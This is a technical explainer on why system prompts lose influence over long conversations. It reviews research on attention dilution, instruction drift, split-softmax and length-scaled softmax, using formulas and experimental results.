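# Why system prompts lose influence in long conversations: attention dilution, positional decay and recency bias

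## How does a system prompt influence a reply written many turns later?

A system prompt is text that an operator, usually a company building a product on a language model, puts at the start of the model's input to govern a whole conversation. It might set a persona or a language, forbid certain topics, or fix the format of every answer. Users normally don't see it. Operators write it once and expect it to apply throughout, but its influence tends to weaken as the conversation grows. *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* (Parvez, 2026) lists losing track of instructions in long conversations among the product's main faults, along with inventing sources and tending to agree with the user.

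A system prompt can lose influence in a long conversation even though the full prompt is usually still in the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces the next word. Explaining this loss requires understanding how the prompt influences replies in the first place.

### One sequence of tokens

A chat model generates a reply by continuing a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that software builds this sequence from the list of messages and adds control tokens to mark where each message starts and who it is from.

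One system prompt in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an instruction to always reply in French. Suppose a user asks what a tourist should do in London, gets an answer in French, and then asks where to eat. Just before the second answer, the model's input contains the system prompt, the London question, the French answer and the question about food, in that order. Each message starts with a marker for its role (system, user or assistant), and the input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's next turn. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

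Vendors label the system prompt differently. In OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models, the "system" message holds settings such as the reasoning effort, while the operator's instructions, usually called the system prompt, go in a "developer" message. Whatever its label, in the standard design the prompt is a series of tokens with low position numbers in the same input sequence as the rest of the conversation. The model treats it differently from other text only to the extent that training has taught it to respond to the markers and the wording.

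### How one token draws on another

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps a vector for every token, called the hidden state, and revises it in a series of layers. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute the probabilities for the next token. Within each layer, a feed-forward network processes each position separately, and attention moves information between positions. A word in the system prompt can therefore affect the computation at a later position only through attention.

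The work happens in attention heads, several per layer. A head multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token $t$ is then compared with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $t$:

$$s_{tj}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{tj}=\frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{i\le t}e^{s_{ti}}},\qquad o_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j$$

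The number $s_{tj}$ is the attention logit, a raw match score. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, stops the scores from growing with that length. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive fractions that sum to one. The head's output $o_t$ is the weighted average of the values. Researchers say that a token attends to, or reads, another token when it gives that token weight.

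Each logit depends on only two tokens, but the attention weight computed from it depends on every token in view. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a logit of 1 lowers the first token's weight to about 0.53, even though its logit is still 2.

Each attention head has its own matrices, so different heads pick out different things. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer and stacks of six layers; GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the hidden state as a running sum to which every head adds its output. Each head's output stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless one of them removes it.

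The sums in the formula stop at $t$ because the causal mask sets the logits of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight. The mask also lets each system prompt token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the prompt's hidden states, keys and values are the same in the fortieth round as in the first (a round is a message and its reply, each of which is a turn). The model's internal representation of the prompt therefore does not fade in a long conversation. However, the query matched against the prompt's keys changes, its distance from the prompt grows, and the number of other keys increases.

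### The system prompt's share of attention

Li and colleagues measured the prompt's hold on a head by adding up the attention weights on its tokens. If the system prompt occupies the first $P$ positions, its attention share is

$$\pi(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{P}\alpha_{tj}$$

It lies between 0 and 1, and it has a direct meaning for the head's output. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, splits that output in two:

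$$o_t=\pi\,\bar v_{\text{prompt}}+(1-\pi)\,\bar v_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\bar v_{\text{prompt}}$ is the weighted average of the values at the prompt's tokens, and $\bar v_{\text{rest}}$ is the same average for everything after them. The share $\pi$ determines how the head mixes the two. Each head has its own $\pi$ for each token the model writes, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 of them per token, and they can differ widely.

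The simplest case is a head that spreads its attention evenly. With $P$ prompt tokens and $N$ others in view, every token gets a weight of $1/(P+N)$, and

$$\pi=\frac{P}{P+N}$$

If attention is spread evenly, a 200-token prompt receives half of it when 200 other tokens have accumulated, a tenth after 1,800 and a hundredth after 19,800. Trained heads don't behave like this, since much of what they gain from training is the ability to find the few relevant tokens among thousands. An untrained network does spread attention roughly evenly, as Xiang confirmed on the starting weights of Pythia-160m, a small research model. The formula therefore serves as a baseline for trained heads. If the prompt's share of a head's attention falls more slowly than $P/(P+N)$, the head retains more attention on the prompt than even averaging would.

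### Three routes from the prompt to the reply

The direct route is the one that $\pi$ measures. As the model begins its answer about restaurants, some attention heads at the last position attend to the instruction about French and add information from it to the hidden state.

The system prompt can also influence the reply by relay, through the tokens of the user's question, which come after the system prompt and can attend to it. For example, a head in an early layer copies some information about the instruction into the hidden state of the question mark after "eat". In a later layer, the last position attends to the question mark and receives that information. Relay therefore needs at least two layers. In the formula above, its contribution is part of $\bar v_{\text{rest}}$, so $\pi$ does not measure it.

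Text can influence a reply even when direct attention to it is blocked, because its content may already have been copied elsewhere in the model. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, blocked the final token from attending to the question at every text layer. This changed the models' answers, but the final token could still get the question's content from punctuation and other tokens in between, which had already absorbed it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) erased the stored keys and values of a trigger phrase that makes a model change language. Erasing them in the late layers alone had no effect, because earlier layers had already added the trigger's information to the hidden state. A tiny $\pi$ in a late layer is therefore poor evidence that the prompt has stopped influencing the reply.

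Relay still depends on how much attention the prompt receives. A token deep in the conversation took in the prompt through its own attention heads, each with its own share $\pi$ at that point. If later relay tokens took in less of the prompt, they have less to pass on.

Finally, a system prompt can influence later replies through the text of earlier ones. After three answers in French, the context contains plenty of French besides the instruction, and the model will tend to continue in French. To measure this kind of influence, Xiang had two small models write freely, 32 times per prompt, and gave short windows of the output to a simple classifier. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still tell prompts in different languages apart with 81% accuracy for one model and 84% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of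 genre. The test covered only three scenes, but a companion measurement supports the same explanation. When two prompts in different languages preceded the same human-written text, the difference they left in the hidden state faded about as fast as the difference left by a single changed word. The language lasted in the first test because the models' own text kept it in the context, but in one of the models, between 4 and 11 of the 32 texts per scene switched language along the way.

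This suggests that some instructions should last longer than others. Each reply written in French reinforces the instruction "Reply in French". An instruction to refer questions about medication to a pharmacist doesn't affect the visible text until somebody asks about medication, perhaps at turn 60, and until then only the direct route and relay can carry it. Visible text can also work against the prompt, since a reply that breaks a rule sets a precedent for the next, though later replies don't always follow it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that coding agents that had already broken an instruction once still followed it 55% of the time afterwards.

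### Fading is different from deletion

Li and colleagues use the term "instruction drift" for a decline in how well replies follow the system prompt while the prompt is still in the context. They saw it within eight rounds of conversation. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which an ordinary chat model was told to begin every response with the letter r. The model complied in turn 1, had stopped by turn 4 and was still failing in turn 10. Newer models also drift, but less. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations with standing constraints, a Gemini model's accuracy fell by up to 12% in three of the set-ups, though it remained fairly high at the end.

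Chat products can also lose a prompt by deleting it. When a conversation outgrows the context window, or a lower limit that the product sets to save money, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. The share $\pi$ no longer applies once the prompt's original words are gone. Google advertises a window of up to a million tokens for its paid Gemini plans, but *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reports complaints that chats lose earlier material far sooner, apparently because the chat product works with a smaller window than the model. If the users are right, the loss comes from deletion rather than from how the model distributes attention.

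A system prompt that has been cut from the context can be hard to tell apart from one that is still there but has lost influence. A model may keep replying in French by following its own earlier replies after the software has cut the instruction, and it may also break an instruction that is still in the context. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found models straying from a brief in six-turn conversations that never filled more than 6.3% of the window, which rules out lost text as the reason. A hosting service may also hide fading by restoring the prompt. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Gemma 4 31B broke its constraints in only two of 363 trials, and one explanation the paper offers is that the service silently re-inserts the system prompt as the model writes. A clean test of fading requires control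 over the exact sequence of tokens, so much of the evidence on mechanisms comes from models that researchers can run themselves.

### The candidate causes

Attention dilution follows from the softmax because every new token adds a term to the denominator, so the prompt's share of attention falls unless its logits rise enough to offset this. Positional decay would lower the logits themselves through rotary encodings, which many models use to represent the distance between tokens. Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first in the context, that receive a lot of attention but contribute little content, so heavy attention to the start of the context need not mean attention to the instructions. Recency bias is a tendency to use text near the end of the context more than its content warrants. Competition from later content can weaken the prompt's influence even when attention to the prompt doesn't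 fall, because a user's latest request may pull the reply in another direction. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* does not rule out this explanation for some of its results.

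## Does attention to the system prompt fall from turn to turn?

The idea that system prompts lose influence because models attend to them less comes largely from Li and colleagues. They built a test for instruction drift and tracked the prompt's attention share π through a few conversations. They then offered a geometric explanation for the share's decline and tried to undo the drift by forcing the share back up. The paper provides good evidence that drift occurs but much weaker evidence that falling attention causes it.

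### Two chatbots talking to each other

Testing for drift takes many long conversations, which are slow to collect from people, so Li and colleagues had two copies of the same model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user, and the other was the agent being tested. The user copy opened with a randomly chosen question, such as what the agent thought of celebrity culture, and the two exchanged messages for eight rounds.

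After the conversation ends, the researchers go back to the transcript and, for each round, replace the user's message with a fixed probe question and have the agent answer again. A short program scores this answer between 0 and 1. The probe and its answer never enter the conversation, so testing the agent in round 3 can't change what it does in round 4. The program always gives the same answer the same score, which isn't guaranteed when a second language model acts as judge.

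The benchmark contains 100 system prompts of five kinds: rules for answering multiple-choice questions, characters to play, formats for the answer, facts to remember, and languages to speak. Each prompt has its own probe and scoring function. For the instruction to always reply in French, the probe is the harmless question about London, and the score is a language detector's confidence that the answer is in French. Other probes tempt the agent to break its rule. An agent told to be very happy and respond with lots of joy is asked to describe its most disappointing experience, and a sentiment analyser scores the reply.

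Li and colleagues ran 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts on Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B. On average, the agent followed its system prompt less and less over the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better on the same test, but its score still dropped by 10%. To check whether the partner's unusual instructions were causing the drift, they also ran a version in which the user copy had no system prompt. They concluded that the partner's prompt was not the cause.

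They also asked the agent the probe question for its partner's system prompt and scored the answer by the partner's rule. This score rose over the rounds. For example, an agent told to speak French would tend to become more cheerful when paired with a relentlessly cheerful partner. The agent never sees its partner's system prompt, so it can only have picked up the behaviour from the partner's messages.

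The agent moved towards its partner's manner, so the conversation itself was influencing it. If the system prompt had only lost weight, the agent should have returned to its default manner instead. Falling attention to the system prompt could be part of the explanation, since the attention it loses must go to other text. But a model can also imitate the text in front of it while attending to its system prompt as much as ever. Self-chat may exaggerate the effect, because few real users keep up one prescribed style for eight rounds.

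### One attention head, twelve conversations

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues generated 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model from the same family. They tracked π through the agent's replies in one attention head, the 11th in the 24th layer. π stayed almost constant within each reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next.

If a head spread its attention evenly, the system prompt's share would fall during the agent's replies as well as when the user's messages arrived. Suppose the system prompt has 100 tokens and the context holds 300 others when the agent starts a 200-token reply. The prompt's share would be 25% at the start of the reply and 16.7% at the end. If the user then sent another 200 tokens, the share would fall to 12.5%. The agent's reply would reduce the share at least as much as the user's message, because even attention gives every token the same weight,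 whoever wrote it. In the head that Li and colleagues measured, the share fell almost entirely between replies, when the user's message arrived.

The number of tokens therefore can't explain this head's behaviour. The user's words may have keys that match the head's queries better than the agent's words do, so they draw more attention away from the prompt. Or a new question may change the queries, so that they match different keys. The plot isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

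The plot also covers only one of LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 heads, and Li and colleagues give no criterion for choosing it. They measured drift in the 70B model and GPT-3.5 but attention in the 7B model, so they did not measure both in any one model. They acknowledge that their results show only that drift and falling attention occur together, and they present the causal link as a hypothesis.

An appendix compares LLaMA2-7B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's preferences that helps turn a text predictor into a chat assistant. After this training, the model gave the system prompt a larger share of its attention, but that share still declined over the rounds. Li and colleagues suspect the underlying problem is that developers trained these models on continuing text or on single exchanges, then used them for open-ended conversations.

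### The cone argument

Li and colleagues also tried to explain the plateaus and the drops with geometry. Hidden states are vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions (8,192 in LLaMA2-70B), and earlier research had found that their directions cluster in a narrow cone. A cone here is a set of vectors that includes every longer or shorter version of each vector in it. A convex cone also includes the sum of any two of its vectors.

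Suppose that all the vectors of the system prompt lie in one convex cone, and that every attention head turns vectors from the cone into other vectors from the cone. Because attention weights are always positive, adding the heads' outputs to a hidden state in the cone can't take it out. The same holds for the next layer, and then for the next token, which starts from the vector that the model has just computed. The agent can therefore keep writing indefinitely without its hidden states leaving the cone.

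The agent doesn't write the user messages, so their vectors may point outside the existing cone. A cone that includes them has to be wider, and the system prompt's directions then take up a smaller part of it. On this account, π plateaus while the agent writes inside a stable cone and drops when a user message widens it.

The theorem for the agent's own text tolerates some slack. The prompt's vectors may stick out of the space that the cone spans by a fraction $\epsilon$ of their length. If the whole bundle lies within an angle $\theta$ of a central direction, then the generated vectors stick out by at most

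$$\tilde\epsilon=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\epsilon^2+\cos^2\theta\,(1-\epsilon^2)}}$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\theta=60°$, this limit is about 0.2. The deviation can double, but it doesn't keep growing as the reply gets longer.

The results for user messages are looser. If user tokens pointed in random directions, the cone would widen to fill the space with probability at least $1-\eta$ after $4D+2\log(1/\eta)$ tokens, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. For LLaMA2-70B that means more than 32,768 tokens, eight times the model's context window, whereas the drift appeared within eight rounds. A second result drops the assumption of random directions and counts dimensions instead. If the prompt's cone has $d_1$ dimensions and the user's messages widen it to $d_2$, the prompt's cone fills a fraction of the wider one that is at most on the order of $\epsilon^{d_2-d_1}$. With $\epsilon=0.1$,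 three new dimensions cut the fraction by a factor of about a thousand.

The proof concerns a much simplified transformer, without feed-forward networks or normalisation steps. It treats the model's final hidden state, rescaled to length one, as the embedding of the next token, whereas a real model has to pick a token from a fixed vocabulary. It also assumes that no head moves a vector out of the cone. This is a strong assumption, because a head that cancels information already in the hidden state may well move the vector out.

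Even if these assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't constrain π. The proof requires the attention weights to be positive but doesn't depend on their size, so it applies equally to a head that gives the system prompt 90% of its attention and one that gives it 1%. The head with even attention can satisfy every condition of the theorem, and its reply can stay inside the cone, yet the prompt's share still falls from 25% to 16.7% during that reply. Whether the reply stays in the cone therefore doesn't determine whether π levels off or drops.

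Deriving attention weights from the cones would require an assumption about how queries match keys, and the theorem makes none. Li and colleagues connect the two by intuition, treating the fraction of the cone that the prompt fills as similar to π. They concede that they compare only the shapes of the cones, not how the tokens' vectors are distributed inside them. The argument may still help explain how user messages pull the model's hidden states in new directions, but this is a different claim from saying that attention to the system prompt falls.

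### Forcing the share back up

If falling attention causes drift, then raising attention should reduce it. Li and colleagues tested this with a method called split-softmax, which changes the attention weights while the model runs and needs no retraining. After a head has computed its weights in the normal way, the software rescales them:

$$\alpha'_{tj}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_{tj} & \text{if token } j \text{ is in the system prompt}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_{tj} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

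The prompt's share rises from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where the exponent $k$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller $k$ gives the prompt a larger share. With $k=0.5$, a share of 0.04 becomes $\sqrt{0.04}=0.20$. Each prompt token then gets five times its former weight and every other token keeps 83% of its own, so the weights still sum to one and the proportions within each group don't change. Setting $k=1$ changes nothing.

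The boost is proportionally largest where the share is smallest. A head that already gives the prompt 64% of its attention rises to 80%. Split-softmax also softens a decline without removing it. If the original share falls by three quarters, from 4% to 1%, the adjusted share falls by half, from 20% to 10%. The software applies the change to every head in every layer, including heads where low attention to the prompt may be useful.

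The experiment therefore also had to measure damage. Li and colleagues asked the agent questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, in the fourth turn of a conversation. They tested LLaMA2-chat-70B in 16-turn conversations, using one system prompt from each of the five categories, which gives 20 ordered pairs. They then varied the strength of split-softmax and two rival methods, and compared the three at equal losses on MMLU.

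All three methods improved adherence but reduced accuracy, and larger gains in adherence came with larger losses in accuracy. The simpler of the two alternatives to split-softmax repeats the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. Split-softmax achieved about the same trade-off without taking up space in the context window. It could also raise adherence further than either alternative, with a larger loss on MMLU.

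So raising attention to the prompt does make this model follow it more closely. This is causal evidence that attention can affect adherence, but it doesn't show that a natural decline in attention caused the drift. Raising attention could improve adherence even if the drift had a different cause.

The results by turn don't fit the hypothesis well. If lost attention were the main problem, split-softmax should help most late in the conversation, when there is the most attention to restore and the formula gives its biggest boosts. But at an equal loss on MMLU, split-softmax did better than repetition near the beginning and worse towards the end. Repetition also raises attention to the instructions, but it puts a fresh copy close to the reply and restates the rule after whatever the user has said. One of these effects may matter more in later turns than the total attention on the original prompt.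 This evidence is tentative, because the test used only 20 pairs of prompts and the scores varied widely.

The third method, classifier-free guidance, runs the model twice at each step, once with the system prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. It worked very well in the first round and much less well later, possibly because the system prompt made less difference to the predictions by then, which left less to exaggerate. But the difference can be small even when the agent is following the prompt perfectly. If the agent has been replying in French, for example, the run without the prompt still has those replies in its context and will probably continue in French too.

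*HIPO* (2026), a paper on training models to follow system prompts, later tested split-softmax on five newer models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and found little benefit. The test items were single exchanges, and in half of them the user's request contradicted the system prompt. Another language model scored compliance from 0 to 1. On the contradictory items, split-softmax raised four models' scores by 0.01 each and lowered the fifth model's score from 0.58 to 0.52. On the other items, four of the five scores fell slightly.

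These results don't refute Li and colleagues, because a single exchange leaves no time for attention to decay. But they are in tension with the finding that split-softmax worked best near the start of a conversation. The newer models may already give the prompt about as much attention as they can use, or extra attention may help more with the older benchmark's simple rules, such as speaking French, than with a contradictory request.

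### Attention falls within a single reply too

Three studies found a decline within single outputs, though Li and colleagues had earlier thought it was specific to chat. They reasoned that a model continuing its own text is in the same position as an agent writing one long reply, and they had seen a plateau within replies.

In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied short control texts placed before a prompt, such as an instruction to write something positive, and learned vectors that serve the same purpose. As the model wrote, attention to the control text fell smoothly along a curve close to $C/(t+D)$, where $t$ is the number of tokens written so far, $D$ represents the text that was already there and $C$ is a constant. They plotted one curve per control method, not per layer or head, so the plot can't show whether individual heads behave like the one in LLaMA2-7B. Control also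 weakened in 512-token outputs from one method, where the first half had the intended sentiment 92% of the time and the second half 75%.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The curve is steep when $D$ is small. With $D=50$, the share falls to 9% of its starting value after 512 tokens. When $D$ is 2,000, as it might be well into a conversation, a 200-token reply lowers the share by only 9%, which could easily look flat on a plot. But the user's next message should then lower it by about the same amount if it is equally long. The curve can therefore explain some of the plateaus that Li and colleagues saw, but not the sharp drops between them.

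Models that write code show a similar decline. In *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, Tian and Zhang (2024) measured the share of last-layer attention that went to the user's description of the program in five code models. This share decreased as the code grew longer, and a gradient-based measure gave similar results. Incorrect programs were also about 60% longer on average than correct ones, which Tian and Zhang take as a sign that dilution causes errors. The difference in length remained among tasks of the same difficulty level, but it is only a correlation, since a model that has misunderstood a problem may write more code for that reason alone.

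In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) measured attention to the first 64 tokens of the prompt during question answering, averaged over all heads of the last layer, with outputs of at most 120 tokens. In one experiment, they kept the question and evidence the same and varied only the amount of neutral filler. The first 64 tokens kept a substantial share of attention when the context was 192 tokens long, but their share was close to zero throughout the answer when it was 1,446 tokens long. Adding text was enough to reduce the share, without any turns of conversation.

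The same study shows that a falling share of attention on the prompt is not a general sign of failure. Marwah and colleagues tested whether low attention to the prompt could identify outputs that had collapsed into heavy repetition. They used AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen bad output as worse than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing gives 0.5. Low attention scored 0.31, so the repetitive outputs tended to have more attention on the prompt than the good ones. Repetition isn't instruction drift, though, and Marwah and colleagues don't claim that their measurements detect drift.

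Measurements in the last layer also miss any influence the prompt has indirectly, through other tokens that carry its information. Xiang agrees with Li and colleagues that falling attention contributes to drift, but considers attention weights an unreliable proxy for how information flows.

### Later evidence from conversations

There is less evidence from actual dialogue. In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured the attention from Qwen2.5-7B's answer tokens to earlier turns in long synthetic dialogues, averaged over layers. Each turn's share of attention fell as the dialogue grew, and important facts from early turns received very little.

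Part of this decrease is arithmetic, because Pang and colleagues scale the scores so that each answer's attention adds up to a fixed total. The average turn gets an eighth of that total when there are eight turns and a thirty-second when there are 32, whatever the model does. The falling average therefore doesn't show whether the turn that matters loses as much as the others. Their measurements also concern facts that a user mentioned early on, which the model needs when a later question depends on them. A system prompt is supposed to apply to every reply, so its share of attention could change differently.

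Pang and colleagues trained the model to quote the turns it needed before answering, which gives some idea of how many errors came from failing to find early text. The share of errors in which the model missed a necessary turn rose from 23.5% in dialogues of eight turns to 35.9% in dialogues of 32 turns. Yet even at 32 turns, the largest group of errors, 38.8%, consisted of wrong answers even though the model had recalled the right turns.

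Some papers explain failures in terms of attention without measuring it. In *Rhea* (Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention), Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute failures in long conversations to attention "drift", "dilution" and "pollution", but their evidence is GPT-4's scores of the replies. Their system stores lasting instructions separately and compresses or drops old replies. On a task that tests whether a model keeps following an earlier instruction, it raised a Mistral model's adherence score from 5.76 to 8.18 out of 10. This shows that rearranging the context helps, but not that attention weights had fallen, because removing old replies also removes bad precedents and competing content. Hong and colleagues also write that standard attention gives equal weight to all tokens, which isn't true of trained heads.

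The attention measurements in *HIPO* suggest that adherence to the system prompt can change a great deal while the prompt's share of attention barely changes. *HIPO* measured attention in 200 single exchanges with Qwen3-1.7B, at the last token before the reply, using the heads in each layer that attend furthest back and averaging over layers. The system prompt received 82.2% of the attention in these heads and the user's message 9.9%. The choice of heads inflates the first figure, and an attention sink at the first token may inflate it too. After training that rewarded compliance, the prompt's share was 82.7%, while the compliance score on contradictory requests had risen from 0.56 to 0.70.

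## Why does adding text shrink the system prompt's share of attention?

Every new token takes some attention weight from the tokens already in the context. How much the system prompt loses through this dilution depends on how well its tokens match the current query compared with the rest of the context, and this relative match varies a lot between attention heads.

### The share formula

Suppose a system prompt has $P$ tokens and the rest of the context has $N$. In some head, every prompt token has a logit that is higher by $g$ than the logit of every other token. The softmax weighs tokens by the exponentials of their logits, so one prompt token counts as much as $e^g$ other tokens, and the prompt's share is

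$$\pi=\frac{P\,e^{g}}{P\,e^{g}+N}$$

With $g=0$ this is the even-attention baseline, $P/(P+N)$. With $g=3$, a prompt token counts about 20 times as much as any other token. For a 500-token prompt, the shares are:

| Logit advantage $g$ | $N$ = 1,500 | $N$ = 7,500 | $N$ = 31,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 87% | 57% | 24% |
| 6 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

To hold the share at one half, $P e^g$ has to equal $N$, so the advantage $g=\ln(N/P)$ has to grow with the logarithm of the other text's length. For the 500-token prompt, $g$ has to be about 1.1 when $N$ is 1,500 and about 4.1 when $N$ is 31,500. Each doubling of the other text adds 0.69 to the required advantage.

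In a real head, logits vary from token to token. The formula still holds exactly if $e^g$ stands for the average exponentiated logit of the prompt tokens divided by the same average for the other tokens. It can then be rearranged as

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=g+\ln P-\ln N$$

The share can fall because $N$ grows, which is dilution in the strict sense, or because $g$ falls. $g$ must have fallen in the sudden drops between replies that Li and colleagues plotted.

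### Why the advantage can't keep up forever

Raising $g$ as the conversation gets longer could keep the share steady, but *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proved that no fixed model can do this indefinitely.

The proof starts with an attention head whose logits all lie within a range of width $\delta$. No token's attention weight can be more than $e^\delta$ times another's, so with $n$ tokens in view, no weight can exceed $e^\delta/n$. A system prompt of $P$ tokens can therefore get at most $Pe^\delta/n$ of the head's attention. If $\delta$ stays the same while $n$ grows, this bound goes to zero.

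We still need to show that $\delta$ can't grow without limit. A model has a finite vocabulary, so only finitely many vectors can enter its first layer. Feed-forward networks are continuous, so they map a closed and bounded set of vectors to another bounded set. Attention takes weighted averages, which can't lie outside the range of the vectors they average. Queries and keys, and therefore logits, stay bounded at every layer, however long the input is. Training can raise the bounds by making the weights larger, but the bounds are fixed once training stops.

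To observe dispersion, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to pick out the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16. With no further training, accuracy fell to 89.7% on 128 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. The items always came from the same distribution, but the head's attention, sharply focused on the right item in small sets, spread out as the sets grew. Attention spread similarly in the first layer of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, when they asked it for the maximum of longer and longer lists.

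Whether dilution matters in a conversation of 20,000 tokens depends on how large $\delta$ is in practice, which can't be determined from the theorem. Veličković and colleagues fed Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found that $\delta$ averaged 5.7 across heads and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. If those values held at greater lengths, a head with the average spread could not give any single token 1% of its attention beyond about 30,000 tokens. The head with the widest spread would not reach that point until about 260 million tokens.

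The limit is looser still for a whole system prompt. In a 32,000-token context, even the average head could give a 500-token prompt 82% of its attention if every prompt token had the highest possible logit and every other token the lowest. Real heads fall well short of that extreme. So the theorem guarantees that the prompt's share eventually vanishes, but the decline within an ordinary context window comes from the logits the head actually computes.

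### Scaling the logits with length

If the advantage has to grow with the logarithm of the context length, a natural correction is to multiply the logits by a factor that grows at the same rate. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) tested whether a model would learn such a factor in training. He gave a 162-million-parameter model a learnable multiplier for each context size up to 1,024 tokens, and after training the multipliers lay close to a logarithmic curve.

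His replacement for the softmax multiplies each logit by $s\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in view and $s$ is a number that each head learns:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{(s\ln n)\,z_j}}{\sum_i e^{(s\ln n)\,z_i}}=\frac{n^{s z_j}}{\sum_i n^{s z_i}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the ordinary logit of token $j$. If the highest logit exceeds all the others by more than $1/s$, its token keeps nearly all the attention however long the context gets. If all the logits lie within $1/s$ of each other, the head spreads its attention, as it would with an ordinary softmax.

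In the share formula, $g$ becomes $g\,s\ln n$. If we choose $s$ so that the correction changes nothing at 2,000 tokens, the prompt's share in the head with $g=3$ is still 87% at that length. At 32,000 tokens, the effective advantage rises to 4.1, and the share is 49% rather than the 24% it would be without the correction. The correction slows the decline in this head but doesn't stop it. A head would need an original advantage of about 7.6 to keep the prompt's share from falling indefinitely.

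Nakanishi tested retrieval by hiding a seven-digit number in a long text and asking models trained on 1,024-token sequences for it. The standard transformer failed beyond short contexts, but the model with the new softmax remained fairly accurate at about ten times the training length. At 8,000 tokens, even the standard model's best head gave the number almost no attention, while the modified model's best heads concentrated on it.

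This comparison probably overstates the effect of dilution. To run the models on longer inputs, Nakanishi also changed a setting of their position encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining them. The standard transformer performed poorly after that change even on short inputs, so the change, rather than competition among tokens, may explain some of its failures.

Theory gives the logarithm some support. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified model, that a multiplier of $\ln n$ marks the boundary between scaling so weak that all the tokens' vectors collapse towards one direction and scaling so strong that each token attends only to itself.

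Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, showed that the right multiplier depends on how many competitors have logits close to the highest one. A plain logarithm is right in the special case where all the competitors are the same distance behind, as in the share formula above, but the gaps between real logits vary. When they tried multipliers based on different powers of $\ln n$, Qwen-7B-Chat, running beyond its training length, predicted text best with powers of about 2 to 2.5. In a small GPT model that learned its own multipliers from scratch, the best fit was a power of 0.4 to 0.5. The advantage needed to resist dilution always grows with length, but no single rate seems to suit every model.

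### What current models do about it

Many released models already rescale their logits for long inputs, usually as part of a method for extending the context window. The most common method is *YaRN* (2023), which stretches a model's position encoding and sharpens its attention. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 use it. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes a different design for Llama 4 Scout, which has no position encoding in some layers and rescales attention on long inputs.

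YaRN's multiplier depends on how far the developers extended the window, and it usually stays the same throughout a conversation. For a fourfold extension, it raises the logits by about 30%, which increases $g$ once, but the share still falls as $N$ grows. Other rules increase the multiplier as the text gets longer. The original Qwen models multiplied logits by $\ln n/\ln n_{\text{train}}$ beyond the training length $n_{\text{train}}$. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) uses $\ln(c+p)/\ln c$ for the token at position $p$, with $c=4{,}000$, which reaches only about 1.26 at position 32,000.

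A growing multiplier seems to work better than a constant one, at least for retrieval. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compared the two in a model that combines standard attention with a kind that needs less compute. Without scaling, the model was poor at finding hidden facts in texts longer than those it had trained on. A constant multiplier of 1.5 helped a fair amount, and one that grew logarithmically helped most.

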